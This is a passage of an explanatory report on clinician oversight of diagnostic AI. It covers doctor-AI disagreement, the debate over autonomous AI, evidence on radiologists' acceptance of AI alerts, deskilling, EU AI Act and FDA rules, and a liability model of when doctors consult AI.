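Doctors can make different errors from the AI partly because they have different information. In the chest X-ray experiment, the clinical history helped radiologists, but the AI did not have it. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) add that doctors have a "gut feeling" developed through years of practice, and that they hear patients describe their illness in ways that may not fit any category in the software.

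A doctor who is less accurate overall can still be right where the AI is wrong. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, but humans often knew the correct diagnosis when the AI failed.

Doctors may not keep the advantage of knowing more about the patient than an AI does, because developers can give an AI the patient's notes and laboratory results, and language models can question patients directly. How well they question patients is disputed. In an Oxford study, lay people who consulted AI about a medical case did much worse than the AI did when it received the full written case. Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about medical AI, concluded that patients usually don't know which details matter, so a doctor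 has to draw them out.

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, who favour letting AI work alone, reply that the participants were passing on someone else's symptoms, and that one of them turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a "bad headache", a mistake a real patient would not have made. They also cite Google's AMIE system, which expert physicians rated favourably for drawing out patients' complaints in 97% of consultations, compared with 50% for physicians. However, those patients were actors, and an actor with a script may be easier to interview than someone who is frightened or confused.

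This reason is stronger for some decisions than for others. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram has little information besides the images, which the AI also has. But the doctor treating the 63-year-old woman with the lung nodule can ask about her breathing, her family and her other illnesses.

### Decisions that depend on the patient's values

Even a perfect diagnosis does not determine the treatment. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding in the gut who arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A scan shows a small clot in an outer branch of the lung's arteries. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding.

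A doctor and an AI may agree that a patient has a small clot but disagree about whether preventing another one is worth the risk of a bleed. Clinical guidelines do not settle that question for small clots. Being "more accurate on average" also means less for this decision than for diagnosing cancer in a nodule, which a biopsy can check, because no test can show which risk the patient should have preferred.

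The doctor can do more than accept or reject the AI's plan. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the plan might lead her to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, a compromise that neither she nor the AI had proposed at first.

A defender of AI could answer that these values are the patient's, not the doctor's. The threshold approach expresses values as a ratio between two harms, and software can ask a patient how much worse a missed cancer would be than a needless biopsy. It could then apply her answer more consistently than a doctor who guesses what she wants. This is a good reply for patients who already know what they want. Others work that out while talking to someone, and how a question is asked can change their answer, whether a doctor or a program asks it.

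This reason supports giving the patient a say, which a doctor can help her use, but it doesn't support deferring to the doctor on how likely the nodule is to be cancer.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

If the hospital dismisses the woman's nodule and it turns out to be cancer, she will want someone to explain the decision. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists among AI's weaknesses that it "cannot bear responsibility". Pozzi and colleagues hold that answering to a patient includes being able to reconstruct the reasons for a decision. A doctor who follows a score she can't explain can tell the patient little more than what the score was.

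The philosophers Kempt and Nagel propose calling in a second doctor whenever the first disagrees with the AI. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility in a way that a doctor and a program can't. Pozzi and colleagues object that this takes time, which a patient with a clot may not have, and that the second doctor may propose a third plan. The rule also doesn't help when the doctor and the AI agree and are both wrong.

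A deeper problem with using answerability to keep doctors in control of each case is that people regularly answer for things they did not do themselves. The head of a hospital laboratory answers for thousands of blood tests that machines run. She can explain why the hospital chose those machines and how often they fail, and she can take one out of service. Someone could answer for a diagnostic AI in the same way, telling a patient that it had been right in 97 of 100 similar cases. Some patients will find that a poor substitute for a reason, though a doctor's explanation of her own hunch may not be much better.

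Holding a doctor responsible for decisions she doesn't really control is worse than either giving her real control or letting the AI decide alone. If she has only a few seconds to approve each of the AI's decisions, the patient can blame her for a mistake, but she can do very little to prevent it.

### Skills for when the AI fails

Hospitals need doctors who can still assess patients without AI in case it stops working or its scores shift. In the example where a new scanner lowered every score, the safest option required doctors to assess all 1,000 patients until the hospital recalibrated the AI. Vara's certified breast-screening system also falls back on human readers if its performance drifts too far.

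Doctors may lose that ability as they come to rely on AI. Researchers have already documented this loss, called deskilling, among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Deskilling is easy to overlook because results can stay good while the AI is running.

Deskilling is an awkward argument for human oversight, however, because the endoscopists were working alongside AI, the arrangement that most defenders of human oversight recommend. A doctor who mostly approves an AI's findings may be no better prepared for its failure than one who has stopped reading scans.

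Doctors need regular practice without the AI to keep their skills, but they can practice without making the final decision. A radiologist could read some scans unaided, record her diagnosis, and then compare it with the AI's answer and, where possible, with the eventual diagnosis. The hospital would pay for her time, but no patient would have to accept a less accurate decision for the sake of her training. Some skills may stop being worth the expense, but that conclusion is reasonable only if the hospital has another plan for when the AI fails.

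### The JAMA case for letting AI work alone

In August 2026, Emanuel and Baker-Butler made the opposing case in *JAMA* with Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that doctors who supervise an AI that outperforms them are likely to make care worse.

According to Medical Economics, the argument starts from five tasks at which language models already rival or outperform physicians: gathering information, making diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing chronic diseases. For example, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with diabetes reached the right insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI,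 compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

The essay then argues that once an AI is consistently better than doctors, adding a doctor makes diagnoses less accurate. It gives two causes. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling, which makes doctors worse supervisors over time while the AI improves. The essay predicts that AI could be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

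GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians using it scored 76%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The figures match a trial described in UVA Health's *Surprise findings about how AI affects doctors' diagnoses*, where physicians without the AI scored 73.7%, only slightly worse than those who had it. But the gap between GPT-4 and the physicians using it is not inevitable, since in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who used GPT-4 scored nearly as well as GPT-4 alone.

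The general claim rests mostly on two reviews. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining humans and AI helped when the humans were better alone and did harm when the AI was better alone. The experiments came from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most predate the models the essay praises. Relying on them seems inconsistent with the essay's dismissal of an 83-study review, which found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of its studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Old experiments may still be a good guide to how people respond to advice, though.

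These findings may be a poor guide to how people respond after practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy (2025)* re-analysed all 74 studies behind that review and attributes its pessimistic conclusion to experiments designed with too little attention to human learning.

The other review, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers 52 clinical studies. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. This finding is weaker than the essay's claim. If a doctor with AI is only as accurate as the AI alone, involving her takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy, and she could justify the extra time by talking to patients or taking responsibility for decisions.

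The rule also has exceptions. In the knee MRI study, clinicians with the AI were more accurate than either the AI or clinicians alone. The essay exempts radiology, where it accepts that AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. It therefore does not contradict the evidence for withholding AI scores, most of which comes from radiology.

Nearly all the studies behind the essay used simulated tasks. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an exception in which an AI questioned 461 real patients online and then recommended treatment. Physicians could see the AI's recommendations, yet their own were worse. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* replies that the study covered simple complaints in virtual urgent care, that the judges of the recommendations were not blinded, and that the AI was too unsure to recommend anything in 21% of cases. If the AI answers only when it is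 confident and leaves the other cases to doctors, that supports dividing cases between them rather than removing doctors.

Better performance on a task may not make patients healthier either. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

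John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, made a similar point about simulations. He also said that some of the cited studies contradict the essay's conclusions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), which cites *Wired*. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he argued more broadly that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, and that physicians "have to be in the loop". That week, the association published a framework that lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology among physicians' lasting duties.

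Whyte may be right about what medicine is, but this doesn't answer the claim that supervision lowers accuracy. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply to such arguments that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, so whatever else doctors contribute has to outweigh the harm that keeping them involved does to patients.

Both AI advocates and physicians have something to gain. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians said that physicians should keep the final say.

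### Whether doctors work as a check

The strongest evidence on how doctors supervise AI in ordinary practice comes from a hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed. When the AI detected a possible pulmonary embolism, it displayed an orange alert and an image of the suspected clot. Radiologists rejected 30% of these findings in the first year and about 12% by the second.

The paper gives three possible explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the AI was usually right. They may have become complacent and stopped checking carefully. Or the hospital may have given them reasons to agree with it, such as avoiding blame for a missed clot.

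The rejection rate can't distinguish between these, because the study had no independent diagnosis for each scan. Suppose 12 of every 100 alerts are false alarms, and radiologists at first reject 11 of those and 19 alerts for real clots.

| Per 100 alerts | False alarms rejected | Real clots rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 11 of 12 | 19 of 88 | 30 |
| Second year, if they learned | 11 of 12 | 1 of 88 | 12 |
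| Second year, if they became complacent | 2 of 12 | 10 of 88 | 12 |

Radiologists who learned would be an excellent check on the AI, while complacent ones would let 10 of its 12 false alarms through. The hospital would see the same 12% in both cases. To tell the two groups apart, it could have experts re-read a random sample of the alerts without seeing the AI's answer.

In the same study, radiologists who viewed the AI's image for about 8% of alerts rejected 19% of its positive findings, as did those who viewed it for 45%. Those who viewed it for 26% rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who viewed the image least often were ignoring the AI, while those who viewed it most often were examining it closely. If so, a high rejection rate does not prove careful supervision.

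The radiologists most inclined to disagree rejected around 65% of positive findings at the start, 30% in the second year and 50% by the fifth. The later rise could mean that some regained their independence. But the typical radiologist read only about five of these scans a month, which works out to roughly seven alerts a year, so individual rates can vary a lot by chance.

When patients were scanned again within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting an AI alert, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in 31% of cases and both found none in 65%. Some of the rejected alerts may therefore have been correct. However, judging by the percentages, there were only about 26 such patients, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

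The learning explanation assumes that doctors notice when outcomes contradict the AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (*PLOS Digital Health*, July 2026). In both, an AI incorrectly sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. The physicians chose whom to treat and saw who recovered.

In the first experiment, the treatment was moderately effective, and equally so, in both groups. The physicians nevertheless judged it highly effective in the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and moderately effective in the others. In the second, patients recovered as often without the treatment as with it, but the physicians did not realise it had no effect. They did no better than lay people had in an earlier study, according to DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over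 evidence* (2026).

People often see cause and effect where there is none, so the second result may reflect how doctors judge treatments in general as much as how they respond to AI. The doctors also had no experience with the disease, which was fictitious, and Vinas and colleagues expect a smaller effect in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment. Even so, the experiments make it harder to assume that the radiologists learned, because the physicians saw the outcomes, whereas a radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient.

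Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, raises the more practical problem that designers and regulators tend to imagine the human in the loop as a well-trained physician with plenty of time. Real clinicians are short of time, tired of computer tasks and sometimes less expert than designers assume. A system that depends on the imagined reviewer for safety can fail without anyone noticing.

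Price also argues that AI may be most valuable where experts are scarcest. One system detects diabetic eye disease without an ophthalmologist. Requiring an ophthalmologist to check every result would take this benefit away from patients who can't see one and who might otherwise not be examined at all.

### Deciding, reviewing and answering

Price notes that people also disagree about what the human in the loop is for. A designer may want the physician to make the system more accurate. A patient may want her to put his interests first, or may feel that a machine's decision is an affront to his dignity. The physician may want to protect her own job and standing. Unless the hospital chooses among these aims, she may serve none of them well.

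The case for letting a doctor decide is strongest when values matter or she has information the AI lacks. Both are usually true of treatment decisions and of diagnoses that depend on talking to or examining the patient. The risk of rare, grave errors is a reason to let the doctor decide only if she would still do less harm than the AI after the hospital has set the AI's threshold properly.

That risk and the doctor's separate information are better reasons to have her review the AI's decisions, because she may catch errors the AI can't. But review helps only if she does catch them, which is more likely if she forms her own view first, has enough time, and later learns the diagnosis. Overruling the AI can also do harm. Pozzi and colleagues mention the 2015 crash of a British rollercoaster, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system. They point out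 that guidelines commonly require that doctors be able to overrule an AI but don't specify when they should.

AI could also check the doctor's work. In September 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash as debate over medical AI* (Landi, 2026) reports that physicians objected. Whether or not his comparison is right, an AI giving a second opinion can point out a doctor's error without having the power to decide.

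Accountability for the outcome requires someone with the authority to change the threshold, order an audit or switch the AI off. A radiologist in the middle of a shift rarely has that authority. Accountability does not by itself require a doctor to decide or review every case. Preserving doctors' skills is a reason for regular practice without AI, whichever role they have.

For the woman with the lung nodule, these roles could belong to different people. An AI that had proved more accurate than her doctor might estimate her chance of cancer, and the doctor would need a specific reason to depart from that estimate, such as a fact the scan didn't show. She and her doctor would decide together whether the chance of cancer justified a biopsy. If the estimate was badly wrong, the head of the hospital's AI programme would owe her an explanation and have to find out whether other patients had received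 the same kind of estimate.

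## What the law and liability ask of clinicians who use AI

The main rules in the European Union and the United States classify AI products by type and purpose. They do not sort individual cases by how unsure the AI or the clinician is, so they do not specify which of an AI's answers a hospital should show.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places strict requirements on "high-risk" AI. A diagnostic AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it. According to MDCG (2025), non-binding guidance endorsed by a group of national representatives on medical devices, AI in device classes IIa, IIb and III qualifies as high-risk, but most AI in class I, the lowest, does not. Neither does AI that a hospital makes for its own use under the in-house exemption.

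"High-risk" here describes the product, not the patient or the AI's score. An AI that scores lung nodules has the same legal status whether it gives the 63-year-old woman a 1, a 5 or a 10.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and the setting (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text as of July 2026). The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" to override the AI or not to use it.

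This last power would let a clinician set the AI aside in a doubtful case, but Article 14 gives no test for when she should. It requires a second check of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Awareness of automation bias may also help little. In the knee MRI study, clinicians followed bad advice even though the researchers had warned them. In the chest X-ray experiment, clinicians' main mistake was treating the AI's score as independent evidence, which a warning against over-reliance would not correct. The requirement that people be able to interpret the output correctly is more relevant, because a developer could explain how much a score adds to what the clinician already sees.

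### Why Article 14 does not yet apply to medical AI

As of December 2026, Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply to any medical device. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many products could stay outside Article 14 even then, because the high-risk rules will apply to those already on the market only if their design changes significantly. AI intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 whether or not its design changes. A developer might therefore hesitate to add a feature that hides middle-range scores if regulators would count it as a significant change.

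Article 14 could also become narrower for medical devices. The European Union's amending law lets the Commission limit the article where device law already gives equivalent protection, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify those cases. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

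Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

### When software counts as a device in the United States

American law first asks whether decision-support software is a medical device at all. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance published in January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

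- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables them to review the basis for those recommendations independently.

The first condition rules out software that reads X-rays, MRI scans or mammograms, even if a radiologist can easily check its findings. The fourth condition therefore matters mainly for software that works from written information, such as an AI that suggests diagnoses from a patient's notes.

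Independent review is meant to keep clinicians from relying primarily on the software's recommendation, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and give a plain account of how they developed and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* states that the software should also show relevant facts about the patient and what is known and unknown. A note that a laboratory result is missing could alert a clinician to a doubtful case, but none of the four conditions requires the software to treat that case differently.

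The fourth condition concerns what developers intend the software to let clinicians do, not what clinicians actually do with it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* reports Price's objection that most clinicians lack the time or expertise for this kind of review. Such a review could also lead a clinician to count the same evidence twice if she and the software have both used the same notes.

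The 2026 guidance is more explicit than the 2022 version that software may give a single recommendation instead of several options, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The sepsis experiment gave no reason to prefer a list of options. In Khanna and colleagues' study, however, wrong advice misled medical students less when it named two drugs instead of one.

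### Products that act alone on some patients

Regulators allow some AI to make decisions without a clinician. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. If the photographs are good enough, the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist, if it detects more than mild disease, or returning for screening in 12 months. Vara's certified breast-screening AI reports clearly normal exams by itself and leaves the rest to radiologists.

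Both products send people clear-cut cases as well as uncertain ones. IDx-DR refers every patient with a positive result, even when the disease is obvious, and clears patients just below its cut-off. Vara's AI passes on both doubtful and highly suspicious exams.

Whether an AI decides a case alone or only assists a physician also affects who is liable. Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, say that the developer is responsible when the AI makes the final decision, and the physician is responsible when it only assists. On that view, if a product acts alone on some patients, its developer could be liable for cancers missed in those patients and the radiologist for cancers missed in the others.

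### How liability could change a doctor's use of AI

Dai and Singh use a mathematical model to examine when a doctor would choose to consult an assistive AI. The model covers the choice between a standard and a nonstandard treatment, such as two doses of a cancer drug, but not diagnosis. Its central assumption is that doctors are safe from lawsuits when they follow the standard of care. Dai and Singh compare current practice with a proposal to make the AI's advice the legal standard.

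| AI recommends | Doctor prescribes | Liable for harm in current practice? | Liable if AI advice is the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Nonstandard | Yes, and more than without AI | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Standard | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | Yes, but less than without AI | No |

Write α for the probability that the standard treatment is right for the patient, as the doctor judges it, and ρ for the AI's accuracy. A doctor who cared only about the patient would use the AI when

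1 − ρ + c / (u + h) ≤ α < ρ − c / (u + h)

Here u is the benefit of the right treatment, h is the harm of the wrong one, and c is the burden that using the AI puts on the patient, including any loss of privacy. If the AI is 80% accurate and c is 5% of u + h, she uses it when α is between 25% and 75%, because outside that range she is already sure enough to decide without it.

The model's other doctors also care about their income and the risk of a lawsuit. Suppose u and h are 50 points each and c is 5. The doctor earns 6 points whenever she uses the AI and an extra 60 for the nonstandard treatment. If that treatment harms the patient, her expected liability is 20 points, or 30 if the AI advised against it and 10 if the AI recommended it. She weighs her own points and the patient's equally. With these invented numbers, the formulas for current practice give the following results.

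| Chance that the standard treatment is right | Best for the patient | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | No AI | Uses the AI but ignores it |
| 17% to 25% | No AI | Does not use the AI |
| 25% to 38% | AI | Does not use the AI |
| 38% to 75% | AI | Uses the AI and follows it |
| 75% to 93% | No AI | Uses the AI and follows it |
| Above 93% | No AI | Uses the AI but ignores it |

At 10%, the doctor is nearly certain that the nonstandard treatment is right. The AI is unlikely to contradict her in a way that matters in court, so she orders the AI for the fee. At 30%, using the AI would improve the patient's expected outcome by 5 points. But the doctor's total, which includes the patient's outcome, is highest without the AI, at 74 points. It falls to 73.2 if she uses the AI and ignores its advice, because ignoring it adds to her liability, and to 67.6 if she follows the advice,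 because that often means giving up the better-paid treatment.

This result assumes that the doctor is paid for using the AI, that a court can see what it recommended, and that contradicting it makes a lawsuit more likely. If contradicting it carried no extra liability, the doctor in the example would use the AI for every patient, but at 30% she would still ignore it because the nonstandard treatment pays so much more. When that treatment pays only a little more, fear of lawsuits can also lead her to give the standard treatment without consulting the AI, since it might recommend something legally riskier.

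Doctors may use an AI less when it is more accurate. If its accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, the first row of the table would shrink from 17% to 12.5%, because contradicting a more accurate AI carries more legal risk. Patients in that row would be no worse off, since the doctor was already ignoring the AI.

Dai and Singh find that insurers would prefer to pay the fee only when the doctor follows the AI. In the example, this would stop the doctor from ordering the AI and ignoring it, but she would still avoid using it at risks between 25% and 38%. It would also give doctors a financial reason to follow bad advice, which is hard to reconcile with the freedom to override the AI that Article 14 is meant to protect.

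Making the AI's advice the legal standard would not clearly solve the problem either, because it would reduce avoidance for some patients but could increase it for others. In diagnosis, it could also make a radiologist liable for departing from a middle-range score that was more likely to mislead her than to help.

### Avoiding AI and withholding it on evidence

A doctor who avoids AI for fear of a lawsuit and a hospital that withholds middle-range scores may both leave doubtful cases without AI. In the model, a case is doubtful when the doctor is unsure of the right treatment, whereas the withholding rules define doubt by the AI's score. In the chest X-ray experiment, AI advice helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, so avoiding AI for fear of liability could remove that advice from some of the cases where it is most useful.

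The model also can't justify withholding, because its doctor always combines the AI's advice with her own judgment correctly, and real clinicians do not.

A hospital can tell whether its rule for withholding AI is based on evidence or on fear of liability by asking whether it would keep the rule if nobody could sue. A rule based on evidence specifies in advance which scores to hide, applies to every clinician who uses the AI, and is backed by results showing that clinicians make fewer harmful errors without the AI's answer. If individual doctors decide when to switch the AI off, their choices may depend instead on their fees and their fear of being sued.

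Withholding an AI score does not remove the legal risk. If a hospital hid a score of 0.45 and the patient turned out to have cancer, the patient's lawyer could still find the score in the hospital's records. The radiologist could reply that she never saw it, but the hospital would have to explain why it hid the score. Its best defence would be evidence it had collected before that patient arrived.

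### What the hospital would have to record

The AI Act also gives hospitals duties, which will apply to medical devices from August 2028. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the AI, monitor how it works, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A hospital that hides scores the instructions tell it to show might breach the duty to follow them, so it should get the developer to add its rule for withholding scores to the instructions.

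Article 26 does not specifically require a record of withheld answers, and an automatic log could show that the AI produced a score but not whether anyone saw it. For each patient, the hospital would need to record the score, the version of the AI, the cut-offs in force, and what appeared on the clinician's screen. If the clinician asked to see a hidden score, the hospital should also record when she asked and what she had concluded beforehand, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the score had changed her mind.

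The hospital would also need to record patients' eventual diagnoses and treatments, including those of patients whose scores it had shown. To learn whether the rule still worked, it could show a random sample of the scores it would normally hide, and record which patients were in the sample. It should record missed disease and unnecessary treatment separately, because a rise in missed treatments can go unnoticed in a single accuracy figure, as Jabbour and colleagues' experiment showed.

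Article 26 requires hospitals to tell people when AI helps make decisions about them, but only for a separate list of sensitive uses, which doesn't include AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The hospital would have to decide for itself whether to tell patients that it had hidden an AI's answer from their doctor.

Six months would be far too short a time to keep logs for cancer. In the German breast-screening study, the planned wait for data on interval cancers was two to three years. A hospital that had deleted its logs by then could not find out whether the AI had produced a score for the women with these cancers without displaying it.
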